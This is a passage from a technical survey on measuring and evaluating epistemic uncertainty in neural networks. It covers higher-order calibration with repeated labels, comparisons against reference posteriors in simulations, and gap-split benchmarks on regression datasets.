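The check depends on how much the coins vary. If the mint produces only fair coins, pairs agree half the time at every n, and the forecaster with a uniform prior is too uncertain about a new coin. The observed agreement rate would also show this. The check tests the prior and the use of the data together, and n alone does not determine the right amount of uncertainty.

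### Calibration with several labels

Comparing predicted with observed agreement across many coins is a form of calibration. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* develops it for any model that outputs a mixture of label distributions, including ensembles and Bayesian networks. The paper groups together all inputs to which the model gives the same mixture. Each input has its own true label distribution, so each group has a mixture of true distributions. The model is higher-order calibrated if its predicted mixture matches the true one in every group.

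Nobody observes the true label distributions directly, so the paper also defines a version that evaluators can check. A model is kth-order calibrated if, in each group, it correctly predicts how often each possible set of k labels occurs. The order of the labels doesn't matter, so there are only k + 1 possible sets when there are two classes. First-order calibration is ordinary calibration. For coin flips, second-order calibration requires the model to correctly predict how often two heads, one head and no heads occur.

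To check it, an evaluator collects k independent labels for each of many inputs in a group and compares the observed frequencies with the predicted ones. The paper measures the difference by how far probability has to move to turn one mixture into the other. It also gives a number of inputs sufficient to estimate the true frequencies to a chosen accuracy. For an error of at most 0.1 on this measure, with 95% confidence, that number is about 1,000 inputs per group with two classes and two labels, about 8,200 with ten classes and two labels, and nearly 13 million with ten classes and ten labels. These figures are upper bounds, but they show why the paper names large label sets as a limitation.

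Higher-order calibration makes the usual split of uncertainty meaningful without any assumption about the data distribution. Besides the aleatoric guarantee described earlier, it implies that the model's mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the true distributions in the group to their mean. The model predicts that mean, so its mutual information is also its average regret in the group under log loss. For example, if half the coins in a group land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, a calibrated model has the mutual information of 0.368 calculated earlier, which is the average regret of predicting 0.5 for every coin.

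The guarantees are weaker with few labels per input. A kth-order calibrated model is also higher-order calibrated, with an additional error of at most the number of classes divided by 2√k. For two classes, this bound is 0.71 with two labels per input and 0.1 with 100, on a scale from 0 to 2. But k labels per input determine the first k moments of the true mixture. Splitting uncertainty by entropy takes more than two labels, but two are enough to split it by variance, because the average of p(1 − p) is half the rate at which two labels disagree.

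The paper tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. It used an image classifier trained in the ordinary way to divide the photographs into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. For each group, it replaced the classifier's prediction with the label sets observed on half the photographs. On the other half, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as the number of labels per set increased, with a clear gain beyond two. All of the epistemic information came from the repeated labels, since the classifier was used only to group the photographs.

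### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, had earlier built the second-order case into training. They give a model two independent answers to each question and train it with ordinary log loss to predict the pair. In effect, the model predicts one answer and then predicts the other after seeing the first. Someone who already knows the right distribution of answers gains nothing from seeing another person's answer, so they call any change in the prediction "cheating". From it they compute the epistemic variance for an answer y:

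P(y) × [P(y again, given y) − P(y)]

This gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the trick coin. They prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its mean and variance are second-order calibrated. The variance then also limits the error in the predicted probability. For instance, among inputs where the variance is 0.0005, the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one at least 95% of the time.

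They compared this method with others on CIFAR-10H, using the human labels to measure each model's actual squared error. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. In the table, SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. The variances and errors are sums over the classes.

| Task and method | Predicted epistemic variance | Actual squared error | KL divergence from human labels |
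|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.15 |
| Standard: SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.15 |
| Standard: evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 1.09 |
| Standard: SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.15 |
| Harder: ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.65 |
| Harder: SNGP trained on pairs | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.65 |

On the standard task, the ensemble and both SNGP models have the same KL divergence to two decimal places, so their expected log scores on single human labels are also nearly equal. These scores did not reflect a large difference in the quality of the models' epistemic estimates. The ensemble's predicted error was only about a quarter of its actual error, ordinary SNGP's was about a tenth, and the pair-trained SNGP's was about 4% too high. When the task became harder, the ensemble's error almost tripled, but its predicted variance stayed the same.

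These results do not show that the estimates respond to data scarcity, because the test images came from the same source as the training images, and scrambling them makes the task harder without removing any examples. Johnson and colleagues came closer in another experiment, in which they trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often in training than later ones. The model had not learned digit 2,506, and seeing the answer "six" made it about four times as likely to give that answer again. It had learned digit 236, and could still give a true second answer after a false first one. Scarce data should produce this pattern, but the experiment did not separate the effect of fewer examples from the effect of the model's limited capacity.

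### How accurately pairs measure calibration

Second-order calibration is hard to check in practice because a modern model's outputs are continuous. Hardly any two inputs receive exactly the same mean and variance, so there are no natural groups to average over. Without further structure, the error in estimating calibration may not shrink as the evaluator collects more pairs. The CIFAR-10H experiment avoided this problem by fixing its 100 groups in advance.

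Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, instead add a small amount of random noise to the model's reported mean and variance. They then use a smooth curve to estimate how often the label is positive, and how often both labels of a pair are positive, at each noisy output. The calibration error is the average gap between these frequencies and the ones the model's mean and variance imply. For two classes and n pairs, they prove that the expected error of their estimate is at most a constant times

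(log n)^1.5 / √n

and that no method can do better than a constant times 1/√n in the worst case. Apart from the logarithm, four times as many pairs halve the error. Their method achieves the same rate for ordinary calibration with single labels, so moving to pairs does not slow the improvement.

The guarantee applies only to the model with the noise added, so users would have to deploy that version. The constant in the guarantee also depends on the amount of noise. With a fixed number of groups, simple averaging already has an error proportional to 1/√n, so Ciosek and colleagues do not claim a faster rate. The advantage of their method is that it does not require anyone to choose the groups.

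The same curves can also correct a model's estimates. In one simulation, Ciosek and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 networks on only 24 examples. The variance among its members had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance of the label probability among inputs with similar outputs. After a correction based on 20,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.74, and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Repeated labels can therefore reveal and largely correct nearly uninformative disagreement in an ensemble trained on very little data, but the correction here needed far more labelled inputs than the training did.

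### Coarse groups can look like scarce data

A calibrated epistemic variance describes how much the true label probabilities vary within a group of inputs that the model treats alike. A model may treat different inputs alike because data is scarce, but it may also do so for other reasons. Suppose a box contains equal numbers of coins that land heads 79% of the time and coins that land heads 21% of the time, and a mark on each coin shows its type. A model that ignores the mark predicts 0.5 for every coin, even if it has seen millions of tosses from the box. Two tosses of the same coin agree about two-thirds of the time, which is also the rate for a coin with a uniform prior and no past tosses.

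In an experiment of this kind, Johnson and colleagues trained a model to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the model's pair predictions correctly indicated that crossing might be unsafe. More demonstrations would not have removed this uncertainty, because the model still could not have seen the patch.

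As with coverage, an average over a group can hide errors in a gap in the training data. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of pairs in a group will agree. In fact, 56% agree in the nine-tenths of the group with plenty of training data, and 96% agree in the tenth that lies in a gap. The overall rate is 60%, so the model passes, although it greatly understates its uncertainty in the gap. Evaluators can avoid this by grouping inputs by the amount of nearby training data as well as by the model's output, provided they can collect repeated labels in the gap.

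Such labels are not always available. A patient has only one outcome, as *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* notes, whereas several doctors can read the same X-ray. The labels must also be independent. If each label is a fair coin toss but one annotator copies another's answer a fifth of the time, 60% of pairs agree. The rate is the same for a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, after one head and one tail, so an evaluator would mistake the copying for epistemic uncertainty.

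Even with perfect labels, a pair test on one trained model cannot distinguish coarse grouping from data scarcity. The evaluator has to change the amount of training data to tell them apart. In the box of marked coins, the agreement rate stays at two-thirds however many more tosses the model sees, unless it learns to use the mark. For an unfamiliar coin under the uniform prior, ten past tosses split evenly lower the rate to 54%.

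## Simulations in which the right uncertainty is known

In a simulation, the evaluator writes the rule that generates the data and so knows the true function at every input, including inputs in a gap in the data. This makes two kinds of test possible. The evaluator can compute the posterior that a prior and a dataset imply, at least to a close approximation, and compare methods that need less computation with it. The evaluator can also generate many new datasets and count how often a method's intervals contain the true value. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, and a high log score does not guarantee a good result on either.

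### One overconfident method, two tasks

The cubic example comes from a comparison of ten methods. Yao and colleagues gave each method the same network, the same prior (a standard normal distribution for each weight) and the true noise level, so that differences between the results would come from how each method approximated the posterior. As a reference, they used the last 10,000 iterations of a 50,000-iteration Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) run. They started every method 20 times and kept the run with the best score on 20 validation points. Those points came from the same two intervals as the training data, so the score did not measure predictions in the gap between them.

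In a second task, the outcome was −(1 + x) sin(1.2x) plus noise with a variance of 0.04. Eighty training inputs lay between −6 and −2 or between 2 and 6, and two lay between −2 and 2, where about a third of the test inputs fell. The table shows the reference and five of the ten methods. Probabilistic backpropagation and Bayes by Backprop use a separate Gaussian for each weight. SGLD and SGHMC are less compute-intensive samplers that work on small batches of data. The widths are averages for 95% prediction intervals.

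| Method | Cubic: width | Cubic: log score | Second task: width | Second task: root mean squared error | Second task: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | 3.09 | −0.42 | 1.79 | 0.85 | −1.40 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 2.01 | −0.25 | 0.81 | 2.92 | −106.78 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.24 | −0.45 | 1.67 | 2.33 | −41.12 |
| Ensemble | 2.12 | −0.27 | 1.50 | 0.90 | −6.65 |
| SGLD | 2.06 | −0.28 | 1.37 | 0.86 | −3.60 |
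| SGHMC | 3.71 | −0.53 | 2.62 | 1.18 | −1.27 |

Probabilistic backpropagation had the best score of all the methods on the cubic task and the worst on the second, yet on both tasks it wrongly included almost no epistemic uncertainty. Its 95% intervals had average widths of 2.01 on the cubic task and 0.81 on the second, while noise alone would give widths of 1.96 and 0.78.

The two functions differ in the middle. Between −1 and 1 the cubic stays within 0.1 of zero, so a network that joins the two sides smoothly will be nearly right. The second function rises to about 0.3 and then falls to about −2.4 within the sparse region, and two training points are not enough to locate those turns. With a noise variance of 0.04, an error of 1 in the mean lowers the log score of a noise-only band by 12.5, and an error of 2 lowers it by 50. The root mean squared error of 2.92 accounts for nearly all of the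 −106.78.

Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the prior. On the cubic task, the prior allowed for more variation in the gap than the function had, so the exact posterior was wider than the function required. They designed the second task so that the prior's uncertainty would match the variation in the data. The match was still rough, since the reference's 95% intervals contained 86% of test outcomes.

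The scores on the cubic task are exaggerated because the test outcomes had little or none of the noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and probabilistic backpropagation could not otherwise have had a root mean squared error of 0.12. Noisy outcomes would have lowered every score, but a band just wide enough for the noise would still have been expected to beat the reference.

The poor scores on the second task reflect both inaccurate means and narrow intervals. SGLD shows the effect of narrow intervals most clearly, because its mean was about as accurate as the reference's. Its intervals were narrower than the reference's and contained 75% of test outcomes, and it scored 2.2 lower. The score still did not rank all the methods sensibly. Another method, with a root mean squared error of 1.86 and intervals 6.57 wide, scored −5.41, ahead of the ensemble. Average interval width can also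 mislead. On the cubic task, Bayes by Backprop had a slightly larger average width than the reference, although its intervals were too narrow in the gap.

Yao and colleagues also tried a classification task in which the network trained on only the lower half of one class's cloud of points and the upper half of the other's, and was tested on points from both whole clouds. One approximation was more accurate than the reference, by 86% to 83%, but its log score was −2.36, against −0.34 for the reference. Here the log score revealed overconfidence that accuracy did not. On an easier task with two well-separated clouds, every method classified all the test points correctly and all the log scores were between −0.03 and 0. Most of the methods understated the uncertainty, but this was almost undetectable from the scores.

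### Wider posteriors with better scores

On the cubic task, a method with too little uncertainty scored best. Deshpande and colleagues constructed linear regression cases in which a method with too much uncertainty can also score best. A formula gives the exact posterior for linear regression, so there is no need to check whether a sampler has converged.

In their first example, the true slope was 1 and the noise variance grew with x, from about 1.1 at x = −2 to 3.1 at x = 2. The model assumed a constant variance of 1. After 100 observations, the exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. They then took a very accurate approximation to this posterior and multiplied its variance by factors of up to 30. The score on 10,000 test points rose, and the highest-scoring version had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99. Because that interval includes zero, an analyst who chose the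 posterior by its test score would conclude that x might not affect the outcome, whereas one using the exact posterior would conclude that it does.

The wider interval is roughly what three or four observations would justify. It scores better because the extra spread in the slope and intercept compensates for the noise the model left out. Letting the model estimate the noise would be a more direct fix, and it would improve the predictions without making the slope look uncertain.

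Their second example needed no deliberate rescaling. They drew 500 observations from the curve −2x − 1 + x², with a noise variance of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. To approximate the posterior they used SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the parameter settings an optimizer visits late in training. A larger learning rate spreads these settings further apart and so gives a wider posterior. SWAG's user has to choose the learning rate and may be tempted to base the choice on the test score.

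Of the five SWAG learning rates tested, the largest gave the best held-out log-likelihood and the worst approximation to the exact posterior. The exact interval for the slope was −1.96 to −1.79, while SWAG's was −4.46 to 0.74. Even with 500 observations, SWAG's interval was wider than the prior's, which ran from −1.96 to 1.96. SWAG still scored well because the model fits a straight line to curved data. Squared residuals around the best line average about 2.5, five times the noise variance the model assumed, so the extra uncertainty about the slope widened the predictions and partly compensated for that low noise variance.

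Both of these models were wrong about the data, but in a third example the model had the right form. Its ten observations came from a line with slope −2 and intercept −1. Some posteriors wider than the exact one scored better, by more than the margins of error. The score peaked and then fell as Deshpande and colleagues widened the posterior further. With so few observations, the exact posterior was centred some way from the true line, and moderate widening put more weight near it. The exact posterior's advantage also holds only on average over the prior, and this line was an unlikely draw, since the prior probability of a slope and intercept at least that extreme is only about 2.5%.

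The two sets of results are opposite because the variance that gives the best held-out log-likelihood is the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. The mean's error was close to zero in the cubic gap, while the misspecified regressions left a large part of the outcome unexplained.

### Redrawing the data

A reference posterior is useful for judging Bayesian approximations, but many methods are not designed to approximate one. Any method that produces intervals can be checked against the true function.

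Sluijterman and colleagues did this for sparse data, drawing 1,000 training inputs from two clumps, around −0.4 and 0.3, with few points near 0. They compared the bootstrap, which trains 50 networks on random resamples of the data, with concrete dropout, a version of Monte Carlo dropout that also learns how often to switch units off. Concrete dropout did better on both of the usual measures. Its test log-likelihood was 0.14, against 0.12 for the bootstrap, and its 80% prediction intervals contained 83% of test outcomes, against 75% for the bootstrap.

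The bootstrap's confidence intervals for the true function, however, widened near 0, where there was little data, and narrowed inside the clumps, while dropout's did the opposite. When Sluijterman and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times, dropout's coverage of the true function was poor between −0.2 and 0.1. The bootstrap's coverage was better but still incorrect, because both methods were substantially biased in the sparse region.

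The procedure they recommend has five steps:

1. Choose a true function and a noise distribution.
2. Draw one set of test inputs and keep it fixed.
3. Draw a training set, train the model and record its intervals at every test input. Repeat this 100 times.
4. At each test input, calculate how often the confidence interval contained the true function, and how likely the prediction intervals were to contain a new outcome.
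5. Average the squared difference between this coverage and the intended level over the test inputs.

The new procedure averages coverage over trained models at one input, whereas the usual coverage figure averages over inputs for one trained model. With 100 repetitions, an observed coverage of 80% for a confidence interval has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure at a single input.

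In one test, the noise varied with the input, but the bootstrap assumed that it was constant. On single test sets, the 90% prediction intervals from the bootstrap and dropout both had coverage near 90%, with the bootstrap slightly closer on average. When coverage was measured at each input, its average squared difference from 90% was 0.011 for the bootstrap and 0.0011 for dropout, or typical misses of about 10 and 3 percentage points.

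The true function can also come from a model fitted to real data. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a random forest to the Boston Housing data, a set of 506 house prices with 13 measurements each, and treated its predictions as the truth. A second forest supplied the noise variance at each input. They then generated new prices for the same houses. For both methods, the coverage of the 80% confidence intervals was typically off by about 38 percentage points. Such a simulation has realistic inputs, but its results depend on how closely the forest resembles the process behind the real prices, and the evaluator has to train the model 100 times.

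### Redrawing the function as well

To find out whether a method's uncertainty would be right for a different function, the evaluator has to vary the function between repetitions of the simulation as well as redraw the data. In a gap in the data, much of a model's error depends on what the function does there, which stays the same if only the data are redrawn. If Yao and colleagues had redrawn their cubic dataset 100 times, the function would have been nearly flat in the middle each time, so prediction intervals that allowed only for noise would have had about the right coverage at every input.

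Deshpande and colleagues list simulation-based calibration among the alternatives to test log-likelihood and credit it to a 2018 paper by Talts and colleagues. The evaluator draws a function from the model's own prior, uses it to generate outcomes at the training inputs, and runs the inference method on them. The evaluator then checks where the function's true value ranks among samples from the method's approximate posterior. If the inference is exact, every rank is equally likely over many repetitions. If the approximate posterior is too narrow, the true value ranks first or last too often.

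For this question, the natural quantity to rank is the function's value at an input in the gap. Suppose its exact posterior standard deviation is 2, as in the earlier example with models A and B, and an approximation gives the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1. The true value will then fall outside the approximation's 95% interval in about 33% of repetitions instead of 5%, a difference that 100 repetitions will easily reveal. The evaluator has to run the method many times but doesn't need a reference posterior.

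A method that ignored the training data and always returned the prior would pass this test, because the true function is itself a draw from the prior. Its uncertainty would be the same near a thousand training points as in a region with none. This failure would be easy to detect with held-out log-likelihood, since the predictions would be poor everywhere. An evaluator can therefore use both checks, and can also confirm directly that the intervals shrink where there is data.

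### What retrained networks leave out

Researchers can also measure the spread of a model's predictions by training it on repeated datasets. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from a known function and trained ten networks on each, with different random starting weights. The variance across all 200 networks comes partly from the choice of dataset and partly from randomness in training. The bias is the gap between the networks' average prediction and the true function.

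The function oscillates rapidly with little noise at inputs below 0.4, and is simple but noisy above that. Only about 18% of the inputs fall below 0.4, so the harder region also has less data. The table compares the 200 networks with several methods' estimates of epistemic variance, averaged over the test inputs.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 training points | Epistemic variance, 500 training points | Average bias, 100 training points |
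|---|---|---|---|
| 200 retrained networks | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 |

With 100 training points, the deep ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the variance across retrained networks. Its members all train on the same dataset and differ only in their random seeds, so their disagreement leaves out the variance that comes from which dataset was drawn. That variance is a large share of the uncertainty due to scarce data. A bootstrap ensemble should recover some of it by resampling the data, but here its estimate was no larger than the deep ensemble's.

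Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such methods capture only part of the variance. But in their own results at 100 points, variational inference gave about twice the variance of the retrained networks, and HMC about 50 times. HMC also estimated the noise level at 9.08, against 0.83 for the retrained networks, so its large epistemic variance seems more likely to come from a poorly tuned run or prior than to reflect appropriate uncertainty.

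None of the methods accounted for bias. In the hard region, networks trained on different datasets smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, so their predictions were similar but wrong. As the training set grew, the epistemic estimates fell, but a large error remained, and the models' noise estimates still included it. The square of the deep ensemble's average bias (0.147) is about three times its epistemic variance.

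This finding also limits the use of retraining as a standard. In a gap in the data, all 200 networks might interpolate smoothly between the two sides, so their variance could be small even if the true function behaved differently there. The evaluator can detect this error in the simulation only because they know the true function.

Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to expect any method to report its own bias, but reply that leaving bias out distorts both the epistemic and the aleatoric uncertainty. Another answer, from Bayesian inference, is that an exact posterior variance already includes bias on average, though it doesn't show the bias's direction. The variance equals the average squared error of the posterior mean over all the functions that the prior and data allow, and for any one function, part of that error would be called bias. This holds only if the prior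 gives a fair account of which functions are likely.

### The prior behind the reference

The main objection to reference posteriors follows from that condition. Comparing a method with an exact posterior tests the inference but assumes the prior is right, and in a gap in the data the uncertainty depends heavily on the prior.

A Gaussian process shows how much. It is a prior over functions under which nearby inputs have similar function values, and a number called the length scale sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Suppose the function's value at any input has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data give its exact values at x = −1 and x = 1. With the commonly used squared-exponential Gaussian process, the exact posterior at x = 0 depends on the length scale as follows.

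| Length scale | Posterior standard deviation at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.17 |

All three rows are exact posteriors from the same data. An approximation that reproduced the third perfectly would be badly overconfident if the first prior were the right one. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), a position paper, argues that Bayesian methods require a prior even where there is no past data, and that an arbitrary choice can bias learning for a long time. It recommends representing ignorance with sets of probability distributions. This avoids committing to one prior, but someone still has to decide how large the set should be in the gap.

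The prior need not be arbitrary. In the Gaussian process example, more training points on either side of the gap would let the modeller estimate the length scale, which sets how quickly the function varies. The estimate would also apply inside the gap if the function varied in the same way there. That assumption is often reasonable, but the training data can't confirm it.

For large networks, even the reference is hard to compute. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on an image classifier of practical size, using 512 specialized processors. The CIFAR-10 run took more computation than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data and produced 720 samples. They measured the distance between the reference class probabilities and those from methods that need less computation. The distance in the table is half the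 sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over test images. For HMC, it is the distance between one run and two others. The last column is for test images corrupted with noise, blur and similar changes.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Distance from reference, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | 89.6% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
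| SGHMC with a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference with independent weights | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

On ordinary images, HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood. On corrupted images, which are unlike anything in the training set, it was the worst of the methods compared, and at high levels of corruption a single ordinary network did better. A model with low accuracy can still have the right uncertainty if it lowers its confidence to match, but HMC's log-likelihood on these images was also poor, so the most faithful posterior available did not give the right uncertainty for them.

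An unsuitable prior is one possible cause, and incomplete sampling is another. Izmailov and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain a sampler has found all the important regions of a posterior. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard check for agreement between separate runs, although some individual weights failed it badly.

They also found that the choice of prior made little difference, and suggest that the network's architecture affects which functions are plausible more than the distribution over its weights does. On a set of film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave log scores of −0.304, −0.311 and −0.317. But these comparisons used ordinary test sets, where training data is plentiful and would override most reasonable priors. Two priors could give similar predictions there and very different ones where data is scarce, so the result does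 not answer the objection for those regions.

Agreement with a reference posterior is therefore evidence that a method correctly computes what its assumptions imply. Yao and colleagues recommend keeping that question separate from the choice of model. A failure to agree, such as that of probabilistic backpropagation in the cubic gap, is informative whatever one thinks of the prior, because the method is meant to approximate that posterior.

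### When prediction is the goal

Deshpande and colleagues take seriously an objection that a practitioner might raise, that it does not matter how close an approximation is to the exact posterior. In many applications, the aim is to predict new outcomes, and a Bayesian method is only one way to do that. Many of the arguments for the exact posterior also assume a correct model, which real analyses almost never have. If an approximation scores better on new data, it may be the better choice even though it is further from the exact posterior.

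The reply is partly convincing for the straight line fitted to a curve. SWAG's wide posterior gave better predictive distributions than the exact posterior for new data from the same source, so anyone who needed only those distributions should have preferred it. But they should not have used its interval for the slope. Nor should they have taken the width of that interval as a sign that 500 observations were too few, since more data of the same kind would not have made a straight line fit the curve.

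The reply is weaker when the test points fall in a gap in the training data. On the cubic task, probabilistic backpropagation predicted better than the reference for that function, but with the same prior it scored −106.78 on the other function. A practitioner has to choose a method before seeing outcomes from the gap, and could not have used an ordinary held-out set, drawn from the same places as the training data, to tell which case applied.

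## Experiments that remove or add training data

To get test outcomes from a gap in real data, an evaluator can remove part of a dataset, train a model on the rest and test it on the removed part. They can also train the same model on larger and smaller samples. In both cases, the evaluator knows where data is scarce and can check whether the model's epistemic uncertainty is higher there. Neither experiment requires a known true function or repeated labels.

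### Gap splits

In 2019, Foong and colleagues turned nine standard regression datasets into tests of this kind. For each input feature, they sorted the examples by that feature, set aside the middle third for testing and trained on the outer two-thirds. A dataset with eight features therefore gives eight of these gap splits.

The table compares average log scores on random splits and gap splits for networks with one hidden layer. The energy data cover the heating of buildings, the naval data cover the wear of a ship's engine, and the power data cover the output of a power station. The single network estimates the noise but not epistemic uncertainty. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the trained network's weights. Its sampled version draws weights from that Gaussian and runs the network with them. Its linearized version treats the network's output as a linear function of the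 weights.

| Method | Energy: ordinary | Energy: gap | Naval: ordinary | Naval: gap | Power: ordinary | Power: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −1.12 | −104.53 | 5.48 | −260.25 | −2.85 | −2.89 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 | −2.86 | −2.88 |
| Variational inference, dependent weights | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 | −2.88 | −2.88 |
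| Linearized Laplace | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 | −2.83 | −2.89 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.08 | 3.19 | 2.20 | −3.41 | −3.45 |

The single network and variational inference with independent weights did well on ordinary splits of the energy and naval data but failed badly on gap splits. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) later found that both methods failed again on the naval gaps. A gap split can therefore reveal false confidence that an ordinary test set does not.

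On the power data, however, the gap made almost no difference, and a model with no epistemic uncertainty scored as well as any other. Foong and colleagues found that, excluding energy and naval, linearized Laplace and variational inference with independent weights performed about equally on the gap splits. Removing the middle third of the data points along one feature may not make prediction much harder, because that feature may matter little or the other features may supply the same information.

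A good gap score can also come from a model that is too uncertain everywhere. Sampled Laplace scored best on the naval gap splits but worst on the ordinary ones, and on a one-dimensional example its error bars filled the whole plot. Foong and colleagues therefore ask for good scores on ordinary splits as well as no disastrous scores on gap splits. This requirement rules out sampled Laplace, but it does not directly check that uncertainty rises in the gap.

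### A disagreement about what the gap score shows

In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, Ober and Rasmussen (2019) ran the same gap splits on neural linear models. In these models, a network turns each input into features, and an exact Bayesian linear regression on those features makes the prediction. Only the last layer of weights has a posterior.

One version scored 8.58 on the ordinary naval splits, almost the best of the ten models compared, and −12,294.53 on the gap splits. Another scored 7.96 and −2.29. Both had a root mean squared error in the gaps that rounds to 0.01, so the difference in their gap scores must come mostly from their predicted variances. An ordinary score of 8.58 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.000045. With a standard deviation that small, an error of 0.007 lowers the score by about 12,000, which suggests that the first version's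 predicted standard deviation barely increased on the worst splits. The second version's almost certainly did increase, since otherwise errors of that size would have lowered its score by thousands too.

Ober and Rasmussen concluded that neural linear models are less prone to overconfidence in gaps in the training data than variational inference with independent weights or Monte Carlo dropout. In *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020), Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues object that log-likelihood measures how well the predicted uncertainty fits the variation in the observed outcomes, not how well it predicts data scarcity. They are right that a good log-likelihood in the gaps is not enough to show that uncertainty tracks scarcity. But they tested a different version of the model on different gaps, so their results do not show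 that Ober and Rasmussen's best version lacked uncertainty in the gaps in the naval dataset.

### Two functions with the same training data

Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, uses a pair of functions that shows how far a gap score depends on luck:

y = x³

y = x³ + 20 exp(−x²) sin(10x)

The training inputs lie between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. At those inputs the extra term in the second function never exceeds 0.37, so 100 noisy training points cannot distinguish the two functions. In the gap between −2 and 2, the extra term swings up and down by as much as 19.5.

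Suppose two models both predict x³ in the gap. One model's predictive uncertainty includes only the noise, and the other's also includes an epistemic standard deviation of 6. Their expected scores, averaged over the gap, are as follows.

| Model | True function is x³ | True function has the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | −2.52 | −6.00 |
| Noise plus epistemic uncertainty | −2.92 | −3.62 |

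If the true function is the smooth one, the noise-only model gets the better score. But it would have been trained on practically the same data and made the same predictions if the function were not smooth in the gap, so it has not learned that the function is smooth there. Gap splits of real data have the same weakness, and the evaluator cannot see the true function in those cases.

Lorsung adds, however, that if a physicist knows in advance that the outcome must be a constant times x³, the narrow band is right and the wide band includes impossible functions. A test that rewards any increase in uncertainty would then favour the wrong model.

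### Comparing uncertainty inside and outside the gap

Thakur and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty directly. They made six gaps in three datasets (Boston house prices, concrete strength, and yacht hull resistance) by removing the data in the middle third of one feature at a time. They chose features that correlate strongly with the outcome, because a model need not be less certain in a gap if the feature does not help prediction.

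They gave each model a fixed noise variance and calculated the epistemic standard deviation as the square root of the total predicted variance minus the noise variance. They then compared the average epistemic standard deviation inside the gap with the average on held-out data outside it. The table shows the percentage change from outside to inside. A 100% increase in the standard deviation quadruples the variance.

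| Method | Yacht: Froude number | Concrete: cement | Concrete: superplasticizer | Boston: rooms | Boston: low-status share | Boston: pupil–teacher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 27 | 121 | 163 | −6 | 19 | 40 |
| Anchored ensemble | 9 | 93 | 149 | −9 | 10 | 31 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | −21 | 41 | 88 | −9 | 6 | −1 |
| Gaussian process | 72 | 76 | 119 | −16 | −2 | 18 |
| Neural linear model | 24 | −6 | 5 | −7 | −6 | −4 |
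| SNGP | 38 | −6 | −3 | −11 | −6 | −7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −52 | 7 | 12 | −16 | −12 | −5 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | −10 | −18 | 11 | −14 | −32 | 20 |
| LUNA | 59 | 56 | 416 | −11 | 29 | 61 |

An anchored ensemble keeps its networks different by pulling each one towards its own random starting point. LUNA is Thakur and colleagues' own method. The bootstrap figure for the yacht data comes from Lorsung's raw values because they contradict the published table, which gives a change of exactly zero.

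Only LUNA and the ordinary ensemble had uncertainty increases of more than one standard deviation (across ten random splits) inside five of the six gaps. That is a lenient threshold, and some of the increases vary widely. For example, LUNA's 416% increase has a standard deviation of 198 percentage points.

On the superplasticizer gap, LUNA and the neural linear model had almost identical log scores, −4.28 and −4.29, although LUNA's epistemic uncertainty rose by 416% and the neural linear model's by 5%. LUNA's predictions were less accurate, with a root mean squared error of 10.13 against 8.47, but its wider band compensated for the larger errors. On the cement gap, the log score had little to do with the change in uncertainty.

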